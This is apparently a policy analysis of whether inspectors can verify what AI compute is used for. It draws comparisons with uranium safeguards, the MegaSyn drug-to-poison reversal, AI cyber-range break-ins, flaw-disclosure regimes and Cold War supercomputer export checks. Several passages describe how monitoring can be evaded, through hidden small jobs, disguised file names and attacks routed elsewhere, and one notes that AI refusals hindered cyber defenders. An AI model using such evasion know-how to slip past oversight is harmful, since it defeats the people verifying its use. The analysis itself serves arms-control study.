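|---|---|---|
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
| Uranium at 20 percent or above, as a pure compound such as an oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks |
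| Uranium at 20 percent or above, as metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |

An inspector with a sample and the right instruments can therefore estimate how close a state is to a weapon. The estimate is the same whether the uranium's owner is a power company or a general who wants a bomb. AP's *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2025 that material enriched to 60 percent was still in Iran. That figure alarmed other governments because enriching uranium from 60 percent to weapons grade takes far less work than enriching natural uranium to 60 percent.

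Negotiators can also agree to change a material's grade. A memorandum between the United States and Iran allows for diluting the enriched uranium, according to Naharnet's *'Very strong' nuclear verification needed in Iran, IAEA head says*, while Iran maintains that it has never sought a bomb. The two sides do not have to agree on whether it has, because diluted uranium is further from a weapon whatever Iran's leaders want. "Intentions are not enough," IAEA head Grossi said in June 2026, as quoted in JNS's *Grossi* (2026), and he called for very strong verification.

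Compute has no such scale. A floating-point operation in a program that designs a cyberattack is the same as one in a program that teaches children French, so no instrument could measure how close a cluster's arithmetic is to producing a weapon. The size of a training run is the nearest equivalent, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models. But a more capable model is usually better at both commercial and military work, so size doesn't show which its owner intends. The ability that a run of a given size produces also changes as researchers find more efficient methods, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be just as dangerous in ten years.

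Uranium is also easier to track after inspectors have verified it. A kilogram in a reactor can't be in a bomb at the same time, and moving it leaves less behind. A trained model can be copied without losing the original, so it can be put to several uses at once. Even perfect accounts of the compute that produced it wouldn't show how many copies exist.

Measurement is not perfect for uranium either. A booklet from the IAEA (1983) put the uncertainty at about 1 percent for plants that handle powders, liquids and gases. At the largest plants, that could amount to more than enough material for a bomb, so inspectors also used cameras and seals. The booklet explains that inspectors could begin with nuclear material partly because it was scarce, expensive and easy to detect. AI chips are also expensive, but companies around the world already own millions of them.

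The second difference is that nuclear inspectors do not try to verify intentions. To plan inspections, the IAEA works out every plausible technical route a state could take to obtain material for a bomb. Its glossary says this analysis "does not involve judgements about a State's intention" to take any of them. For states that have accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, its definition of diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown". If 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium disappear, the inspectors can report a problem without finding out who took it or why.

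Compute accounting could adopt the same rule for unexplained chip-hours. A state that couldn't account for enough of them would have broken the agreement, even if nobody learned what the chips had been used for. But the rule would not help with chip-hours the state had explained. Declared nuclear material gives inspectors some assurance because they know its grade and can check that it is still there, whereas they could do neither with declared research.

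In nuclear safeguards, too, the same material can have both permitted and forbidden military uses. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons may still use nuclear material to power submarines. They can arrange with the IAEA to suspend safeguards on that material, but must promise not to use it for weapons in the meantime. While the material is in a submarine program, other governments must rely more on that promise and less on measurement. Compute accounting would leave them similarly reliant on promises for every declared research program.

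Vaynman and Volpe qualify the contrast with uranium. They classify peaceful and military nuclear programs as hard to distinguish because the two have so much in common. In their view, states have been able to accept intrusive inspections because nuclear technology is niche, so a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

AI is much more widespread, and an inspector in a large data center might be close to the secrets of banks, hospitals, software companies and the armed forces at once. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used. States need detailed inspections to detect cheating with such a technology, but those inspections reveal too much other information. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had failed to reach agreements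 on almost every technology in this zone, including drones and cyber weapons. Hickey considers AI models widely integrated and generally hard to distinguish, which would put them in the dead zone too.

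## The same computation used for protection and for attack

If one workload fits many purposes, someone should be able to reverse a program's aim with almost no change to its computing. Drug design and computer security are good test cases because the knowledge that protects people in these fields can also be used to hurt them.

### A drug company reverses its software

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try such misuse with their own software. They and their colleagues published the result in *Nature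 Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

The software, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores each one on its predicted behavior. *Using Artificial Intelligence Drug Discovery to Design Chemical Weapons* quotes the paper's explanation that a molecule normally gains points for acting on the intended target in the body and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers made predicted toxicity earn points instead of losing them. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, the program generated about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new substances predicted to be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina said the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

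The researchers did not set out to measure power use, but the program's design suggests what it would have been. A processor takes as long to add a number to a score as to subtract it. At the 100 watts assumed in the table, a six-hour run on the Mac would have used 0.6 kilowatt-hours.

| | Search for a drug | Search for a poison | In a meter reading or chip log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 0.6 kWh | About 0.6 kWh | Yes |
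| Work per molecule | Propose, predict, score | Propose, predict, score | Yes, as operations |
| Memory | The models and a growing list | The models and a growing list | Yes, as an amount |
| Effect of toxicity on the score | Lowers it | Raises it | No |
| Molecules on the list | Possible medicines | Possible poisons | No |

Two real runs would not match exactly, because one search might find larger molecules than the other, but two searches for drugs against different diseases could differ in the same way. Even knowing the biological target might not have helped an inspector, since the company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target as the nerve agent. Such medicines can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

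The researchers had reversed the program's objective so that it searched for poisons. An inspector who read the scoring rule would have learned this, and might reasonably have called the program offensive. But the researchers' intention was protective throughout. They wanted to warn people about the danger, and they later briefed the White House's science office.

A six-hour run on an old Mac is weak evidence about programs with 100,000 chips. A state that wanted new chemical weapons might train large specialized models, and those training runs could look unusual. But it might not need such models, and a job as small as the Mac run would never appear in a register of advanced AI chips.

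A list of molecules is also far from a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not work in practice. The Collaborations team stopped before narrowing down the list or testing anything. Continuing would require a laboratory and raw materials, which chemical weapons inspectors know how to examine. Computer attacks need no such materials, so inspectors in that field have less to look for once the computing ends.

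### Why both sides look for the same flaws

Suppose an online shop's refund page never checks whether it has already paid a refund. A programmer could fix this by adding the check, and a thief could exploit it by claiming the same refund repeatedly. Both would first have to find the flaw, and both would probably confirm it by claiming the same refund twice.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. An exploit is a program or a series of steps that takes advantage of a flaw. Defenders write exploits as well as attackers, because a maker with a long queue of reports wants evidence that a flaw is real. Both sides can therefore do the same work to find a flaw and write an exploit for it, before defenders write a repair or attackers choose a victim.

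The refund error is a logic bug, meaning the software breaks a rule its designers took for granted. Such bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools can detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. If this holds more widely, someone searching for flaws may need little more than a model that reads code, which a chip runs as ordinary inference.

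### Proofs that uncover bugs

Formal verification is one of the most defensive uses of computing. Programmers write a mathematical proof that software has a certain property, and another program checks every step of the proof. Normal testing shows only how the software behaves on the inputs they try.

Software verification used to be extremely slow, and verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's Claude model, in work done with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, and that the proofs cover the compiled code, the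 version that a computer runs.

Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Trying to prove that code is safe can expose such bugs because the proof cannot succeed while they remain, and in some cases Claude had to patch the code before it could finish. An attacker could use a list of these bugs against anyone who has not yet installed the repaired version of the library. A state could run the same project on the same chips and keep only the list of bugs.

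### Break-ins ordered by a defender

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts, to measure how well AI models can attack computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on about 20 computers. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

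The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy. Designers of earlier ranges had put in a weak path for the models to find. Zero Energy has no such path, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and gives these results for three OpenAI models:

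| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The institute had also turned off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with the models. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, outside simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, some in widely used software. The model still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

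On Zero Energy, a government agency, the AI Security Institute, ordered attacks on a simulated company network to find out how much danger real networks are in, and 23 of the attacks succeeded. A military hacking unit could run the same model on a copy of a foreign company's network to rehearse a break-in. The chips would do the same kind of work in both cases, and the unit's progress report would read much like the blog post in which the institute announced its results.

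At $2 per chip-hour, the $168 cost of one attempt would buy 84 chip-hours. The 10.8 million chip-hours that inspectors left unverified in each of the three states would therefore be enough for nearly 130,000 attempts. The number may be higher, because the price of using a model usually covers more than the chips.

OpenAI has responded by deciding who may use its models for which tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that AI models had hindered many defenders by refusing their requests, so OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, OpenAI later offered these and other defenders $1 billion in subsidized access and support on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. Vetting customers helps because the same request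 may come from a bank's security team or from a thief who claims to work there.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies were testing unreleased models at the time. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

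Anthropic and OpenAI said the tests were defensive, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Consistent with this, they then told the public to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, and brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Someone planning to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep them secret.

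A rival government might still worry, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes as well as protecting them. There is no public evidence that the NSA plans to use these findings against anyone, but examining the chips that produced them could not settle the question. The computing was finished before the companies and the government agreed on what to make public.

Mathematical weaknesses also stay useful longer than most software flaws. Developers can often fix a software flaw within days, but replacing a type of cryptography means changing every system that relies on it. If even Anthropic and OpenAI need until 2027, many hospitals and small governments will take longer. Until they finish, anyone who knows the details of a weakness will have an advantage over them.

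*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), from The Rupture Brief, reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. These mixed statements would not have reassured a foreign government that had to guess how much the Americans could now read.

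### Who hears about a flaw first

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the software's maker, sell the flaw or keep it. The Zero Day Initiative, which began in 2005, buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the makers before publishing them. The French company Vupen looked for flaws to sell to police forces and intelligence agencies, which used them for both defense and attack. In 2012 Vupen won a hacking contest by breaking into Google's Chrome browser, and chose not to give Google the details. A researcher could do the same week of work on the same browser and sell the result to either kind of buyer.

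Governments make this choice too, and the United States has a formal procedure for it called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A federal agency that finds a flaw must notify a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommend disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to object, and agencies that disagree then have seven more to reach a compromise. If they fail, a review board with members from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments votes. The members are supposed to consider how common the software is, how much people rely on it and how much harm the flaw could do. If nobody wants to keep a flaw secret, the software's maker should hear about it in less than three weeks.

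China's main rules on security flaws took effect on 1 September 2021 and apply mostly to companies and researchers. A company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry passes reports on to the police ministry and the national computer emergency response team. People who discover flaws generally may not publish them before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

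| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whose findings the rules cover | Federal agencies' | Companies' and independent researchers' |
| When the government learns of a company's finding | When the company chooses to report it, in most cases | Within two days, if the flaw is in the company's own product |
| Who decides on disclosure | A board of government agencies | The maker must repair the flaw; the rules limit earlier publication |
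| Keeping a flaw for attack | Allowed after review | Not mentioned |

The Chinese government has enforced its expectation that companies tell it about software flaws early. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it. Log4j is a free tool that a huge number of websites used, and the report helped defenders everywhere. The next month, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

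A rival could see a threat in either system. The American government openly reserves the right to keep flaws for attacks, and critics say that non-disclosure agreements keep some flaws from getting a proper review. The Chinese rules require repairs, but they also let the state see flaws before they are repaired, and China has not published a comparable review process for the flaws its own agencies find. In both countries, the same discovery can lead to a patch or a break-in, depending on what officials decide in private.

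AI may also weaken one of the usual reasons for keeping a flaw secret. The NSA has used the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for flaws that it believes only the United States can exploit, sometimes because doing so takes a great deal of computing. That belief may not stay true for long if AI skills spread. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a test by the AI Security Institute in which models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the best closed ones. If an agency keeps a flaw secret because only the best model can find it, others may be able to find it with a downloadable model within months.

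### Counting the patches

Published patches are better evidence of a defensive purpose than power readings, and inspectors could collect them without entering a data center. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, for example, links to a public dashboard of flaws the company has reported and to a service that checks open-source software for flaws at the maintainers' request. A state that had found thousands of flaws and reported none would need to explain why.

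Outsiders do not know how many flaws a program has found. Suppose State B finds 1,000 flaws and reports all of them, while State C finds 1,200, reports 1,000 and keeps 200 secret. The public record would show 1,000 patches for each. Inspectors could not infer the 200 unreported flaws from the chip-hours, because the number of flaws found per chip-hour depends on the model, the software under examination and luck. The price of computing also varies widely. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token test on a cyber range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

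State C would lose some opportunities for attack by reporting the flaws it found. But many of these flaws would be in software that its own hospitals and ministries run, so it would want those repaired anyway.

### Traces that might separate the two

Defensive and offensive work differ in some ways that instruments could detect. The published accuracy of workload classifiers does not show how well the classifiers would distinguish a proof from an attack. The strengths in this table are estimates based on how each kind of work is done.

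| Trace | Where it would appear | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Long periods of proof checking | Ordinary processors stay busy while AI chips wait | A fair sign of formal verification, but a weak sign of defense |
| Repeated building and testing of the same software | Ordinary processors and storage | Weak, since attackers also test against many versions |
| Practice on simulated networks | Ordinary processors and traffic inside the site | Almost none |
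| Contact with networks outside | Traffic crossing the site boundary | Strong if inspectors know the destination and whether its owner agreed; weak from volume alone |

Proof checking is the most promising sign of defense. Suppose half of all defensive programs did a lot of it and only a quarter of offensive ones did. An inspector who began with even odds and saw heavy proof checking would then be 67 percent sure that the program was defensive. This ratio of 2 is much stronger evidence than the ratio of 1.1 considered earlier. However, mathematicians, chip designers, and AI developers who want to teach models to reason also check proofs.

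The trace may also be too small to notice in a large program. If each of the 180 million lines in Anthropic's project were about ten tokens long, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could write them in roughly 4,000 chip-hours, assuming 10 percent utilization. Failed attempts would add to that, but even a hundred times as much writing would take only 0.2 percent of the chip time of State A, B or C. Inspectors would do better to look for the ordinary processors that check the proofs, which a register of AI chips might leave out.

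An inspector can learn even less about purpose from practice on simulated networks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that developers can generate training data through self-play, in which AI agents compete against each other. If one agent attacks a network and another defends it, both improve in the same training run, and the owner can then deploy either one.

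Attacks on real targets leave the clearest trace, because an agent has to send commands to a network outside the site and wait for replies. Traffic between a research cluster and a foreign power company that had not agreed to a test would give inspectors excellent evidence of a break-in. Monitors that record only the volume of traffic would probably miss it, because commands are mostly text and therefore small compared with the backups and software updates that cross the boundary every day. Lohn also describes how states send their attacks through networks that are hard to trace back to them, so State C could develop its agents in the inspected data center and launch them from somewhere else.

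Even if the inspectors found a real intrusion, they still wouldn't know State B's purpose. According to Lohn, governments break into rivals' networks partly for defense, to learn what an adversary is planning or to stop an attack before it happens. The rival's security team would have to decide how to respond before learning whether the intrusion was defensive or offensive.

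## Earlier attempts to verify what a supercomputer was used for

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States sold other countries supercomputers that could forecast the weather or help design nuclear weapons. Many sales came with conditions on the end use, the export-control term for what a buyer does with a controlled item, and American officials had to check whether buyers kept to them. In some cases the officials could learn who was using a machine and which programs it ran, which is more than the inspectors of States A, B and C can learn. If the officials still struggled to establish a machine's purpose, an inspector with only chip-hours and power readings is unlikely to do better.

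### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the summer monsoon. Such a machine could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (1986). It could also be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Many officials in Washington were suspicious because India had already exploded a nuclear device and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union.

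The two governments argued about safeguards for a year. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and to have the right to make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. Negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 and kept the details secret, but the Americans had reportedly dropped both demands.

The final agreements followed in October 1987. India had asked for the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, but settled for the single-processor XMP-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian spokesman said the country needed the computer for research on the monsoon and agriculture. The smaller machine gave the United States some protection even if India broke its word, because designing weapons on it would also take longer.

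Access to the machine was also limited. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a Times of India report that aeronautical researchers had asked to use the weather service's Cray for "urgent calculations". The researchers, who were working on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, were turned away. The article doesn't say whether an Indian or an American refused them, or who guarded the machine.

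Cray cited this incident as evidence that safeguards worked, but the company had hoped to sell India a second machine, so it was not a neutral judge. The researchers involved had also asked openly. If a meteorologist had quietly run a job for a friend at a missile laboratory, newspapers would probably never have reported it.

Still, guards who ask visitors where they work and turn some away can help exclude uses that measurements of the computer can't distinguish. Weather forecasting and aircraft design both simulate moving air, for example, and may need similar machines. Export officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, lists weather forecasting at 20,000 to 22,000 MTOPS. Advanced aircraft design and simulating the impact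 of blasts on underground structures fall in the same range. An inspector who knew only the size of a job could not have told these three apart.

The second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed. American officials spent two years arguing about how to keep the $10 million machine from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up in December 1992. A research institute is probably harder to safeguard than a weather service, because its scientists work on many subjects and a guard can't easily tell which subjects don't belong there.

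India had meanwhile built its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. By 1993 the latest version was 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had tried to buy, and India could use it in its nuclear program without asking anyone. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a think tank, thought this vindicated the American policy, since the United States had at least not supplied the machine. But the Param was not subject to any of the disputed safeguards, and American officials had no right to inspect it.

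### A policeman for a weather computer

In China, the United States monitored a supercomputer's use more directly. According to The Next Platform, a technology news site, IBM needed an export license to install the machine at the China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service. The US government required an American citizen to check the machine's logs and report every three months. IBM assigned Zaphiris Christidis, an employee already in China adapting weather software to the company's supercomputers.

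Each time someone ran a program, the computer logged the name of the program file and how long the job ran. The name was weak evidence of what the program did, because users can call a file whatever they like. Christidis pointed out that nobody would name one NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe. Someone hiding a bomb simulation could give it the name of a weather model in a few seconds.

Christidis therefore looked for patterns in the logs. Every quarter he collected them all, sorted the jobs by user and application, calculated statistics and wrote a report, which IBM's Washington office passed to the government. Officials from the US embassy, and occasionally from the Defense Department, visited to ask what he thought the machine was doing. He never found anything that looked remotely suspicious.

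Sorting jobs this way is more useful than reading their names. A weather service typically runs the same forecasting model at the same hours every day, and each run takes about as long as the last. If a program with a familiar name ran for five times as long as usual, or if only one person used it, an inspector would have reason to ask about it. Christidis also knew the software well enough to judge what was normal.

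But a job could have been too small to stand out. The Chinese machine was rated at 1.65 petaflops, or 1.65 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Johnson's list puts nuclear blast simulation on computers of about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS. The two units are not quite the same, but treating them as equal gives a rough comparison:

1.65 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2.1 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 78,000

At full speed, the Chinese machine could do in under two minutes what the fastest computer in that range could do in 90 days. Weapons designers with a faster machine would probably want more detailed simulations, which take longer. Even so, an hour of such work spread over three months could be mistaken for a few failed test runs.

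Christidis also worked for the company that had sold the machine, and that company had an interest in a clean report. In The Next Platform's view, the report was clean because the Chinese government would never have chosen an IBM machine for classified work. If so, Christidis was right about this computer, but his logs contained almost no information about China's weapons research, because they would have looked the same whether or not China was simulating warheads on its own computers.

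### Finding the machine but not its use

Most exported supercomputers had no one on site to monitor their use. From January 1996, American companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China without a license, but sales to military buyers needed one from 2,000 MTOPS. The seller had to determine whether the buyer was civilian or military. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes some companies that didn't know who ended up with their machines, and one that had listed the end use of several as "resale". An IBM subsidiary paid a fine of $8.5 million after seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

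Congress required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to about 50 countries of concern. GAO found that such visits, as traditionally conducted, verified a computer's location but not its use. Experts at the Department of Energy's laboratories told GAO that what a computer was doing was easy to conceal. The visiting officials had no specific training in computers. Specialists could have examined the data inside the machines, but GAO judged that this would be costly and intrusive.

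A license could give the government stronger tools by requiring the buyer to accept log inspections, short-notice visits or remote monitoring. But Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, and that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter responsible for checking that buyers kept to their safeguards.

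A year later, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported that in the first year of the new law, American companies had exported 390 machines that required a visit, and the Commerce Department had completed 104 of those visits.

| Destination | Machines exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
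| Total | 390 | 104 |

All 104 results were favorable, which meant an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the sale. The guidelines told officials to note the serial number and any upgrades, ask who could use the machine remotely and why, and consider whether the activities on site matched the stated end use and whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site.

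The more likely a visitor was to notice misuse, the more reassuring a favorable visit is. Suppose one buyer in ten was misusing its machine and a visitor with no computer training would have noticed one such case in twenty. A favorable visit would then lower the probability of misuse from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. The visit would be much better evidence that the buyer still had the computer, because a visitor could hardly overlook a missing one.

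The visits did produce one apparent success. During a check that was still unfinished when GAO reported, officials found that two computers sent to a distributor might have gone on to a military buyer, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation. The rules required a license for military buyers, so officials could identify a possible violation from who had the machines, without knowing what the buyer was computing.

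China limited the visits more than any other large buyer. It allowed none until June 1998, when the two governments made an arrangement that Johnson describes. China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check, and decided whether and when to hold it. American diplomats could attend only if China invited them. No check could happen more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer could have used it for weather research until then and for anything else afterwards. In 2024, checks in China still needed Chinese approval and had to take place within 180 days, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024). In other countries, American officials had up to five years.

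### A secret site in Israel

Sometimes the American government knew in advance that it would not be able to check how a supercomputer was used. Cray applied to sell a computer rated at 2,625 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to Israel's Ministry of Defense for a secret military site. In October 1995, experts from five federal agencies voted against the sale because nobody could verify the machine's use there. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* quotes a Cray official who said the computer "was going into a black hole".

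The experts had more information about this buyer than an inspector could get from any compute count. They knew the customer was the defense ministry, and the Wisconsin Project's sources said the machine was for Israel's intelligence services. A Cray official said it would be used to make and break codes. But officials worried that it could also be used to design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and knowing the sponsor and the declared use did not rule this out.

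The sale went ahead after the government stopped treating computers below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers, which meant the machine no longer needed a security plan. The government had decided that computers of this size no longer justified the effort of verifying their use. It had not found a way to verify how this one would be used, and the site was as closed as before.

### Locks, recorders and tags

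In 1999, a committee of the US House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox published a report on China's efforts to acquire American military technology. The report reviewed several ways to improve checks on exported computers. Researchers had been developing most of these methods since at least 1994, and RAND, a policy research organization, had examined one of them, electronic tags, in a 1996 study.

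| Proposal | What it would do | Difficulty on an AI research cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system that runs only approved programs | Block everything else | The same approved training program can produce a model for shops or for spies |
| "Black box" recorder, like an aircraft's | Keep a secure record of activity | An accurate record of a job may not mention its purpose |
| "Meltdown" software | Stop the computer unless the manufacturer updates it on time | Someone still has to decide whether the owner deserves the update |
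| Automated log auditing | Find the few suspicious jobs in a huge log | Researchers run unusual jobs all the time |
| Electronic tag | Report the machine's position | The machine may stay where it is and change its work |

The committee noted that none of the technical safeguards had yet proved cheap, sensitive and hard to evade. It was most hopeful about the auditing software. Controlled operating systems seemed most suitable for weather centers, oil companies, banks and similar sites, which run a fairly stable set of programs. A weather computer's list of approved programs shows fairly well what the computer may be used for. Such a list would reveal much less about State A, B or C, since each would want approval for general software that trains and runs models.

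Kimpson's more modern method for flagging undeclared work on a GPU is similar to the approved-programs list, and it too works only if someone can describe the permitted work beforehand.

### A ban on simulating the bomb

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers banned a type of computation instead of setting conditions for a particular machine. Section T of the agreement's first annex lists activities that could help Iran develop a nuclear explosive device. The first entry, as published with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), is "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices".

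The ban on computer models of nuclear explosions applies regardless of Iran's intent. Such a model would have broken the agreement even if Iran had wanted it only to plan shelters for its own cities. The next two entries cover detonation systems and high-speed cameras, which have other uses, and allow exceptions for equipment that a joint commission approves "for non-nuclear purposes" and places under monitoring. The entry on computer models has no such exception and doesn't mention monitoring.

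By 2017, governments and experts were arguing about whether the IAEA could verify Section T. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, said "our tools are limited" and asked the parties for more clarity. Russia had long resisted letting the agency expand into disarmament and was reluctant to give it new tools for this purpose.

In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) argued that the critics were exaggerating. The agreement tasked the agency with verifying all of Iran's nuclear commitments, and the agency had reported that it was doing so for Section T. It reportedly believed that its ordinary inspection powers covered 90 to 95 percent of this work, and no case had yet arisen that fell outside them. If one did, the agency could demand access to any site, military or civilian. Blanc also opposed a detailed list of forbidden equipment, because Iran could then use anything just below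 the limits.

These are good answers about buildings and equipment, but weaker ones about computer models. Under the agreement's access rules, a dispute over an undeclared site could take 24 days: 14 for Iran and the agency to find a solution, seven for the joint commission to advise, and three for Iran to act on the advice. Uranium can leave traces in a building for much longer than that, but someone can move a file to another computer in seconds. The agency would also have needed some reason to suspect a particular site, and a weapons model doesn't require an unusual site. A Department of Energy study that GAO cited in 1998 found personal computers adequate for designing the simple weapons that a new nuclear state would probably build.

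The most detailed public accusation was based on scientific papers. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed several hundred recent Iranian publications and examined 157 that discussed technology relevant to weapons, with an emphasis on computer modeling. They concluded that Iran was probably violating the ban by spreading the work across universities and presenting it as civilian or ordinary military research. They described such modeling as "easily disguised with cover stories".

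If they are right about the disguises, the papers are also hard to weigh as evidence. A simulation of metal under a sudden shock may interest both bomb designers and armor designers. The researchers selected the 157 papers for their relevance to weapons, so the number alone doesn't show that Iran published more of this work than a country with no weapons program would. The range of topics and the authors' links to known weapons institutions are stronger evidence, because they help show who might want the results. An inspector could not have found either by measuring how much computing the universities used.

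Nobody is verifying Section T now. The section had no expiry date, but the agreement containing it collapsed. The United States withdrew in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes how Britain, France and Germany restored earlier UN sanctions in September 2025 through a procedure called snapback. Iran rejects the snapback and says that all restrictions in Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025). Iran International reported that Iran, Russia and China had told the IAEA that its mandate to report on the agreement was over.

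A new agreement may restore some form of the ban. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not "procure or develop nuclear weapons", and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal (Xinhua, *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU*, 2026). A commentary in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The United States and Iran Reach a Deal but Agree to Little* observed that the interim deal did not seem to address how to verify that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Inspectors still had more basic problems in November, when Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that they had not been able to enter the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran had also not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, which is much easier to detect than a computer model.

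### Would a resident inspector help with an AI cluster?

The weather computers were the most successful of these cases. Each machine had a single user with a narrow task. The Chinese one had a resident expert with access to every log, and access to the Indian one was controlled closely enough that missile researchers were turned away. A weather service also publishes forecasts every day, so outsiders might notice if its computer spent most of its time on something else. These conditions make large-scale misuse unlikely, though they don't prove that nobody misused the machines.

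Some AI clusters could meet similar conditions. If a state set aside 5,000 chips to run one approved model for its hospitals, a resident inspector could learn the normal pattern of requests, check which organizations had accounts and look into anything odd. Two rival states could agree to do as much of their computing as possible at such sites, so that each had to guess what fewer of the other's chips were used for.

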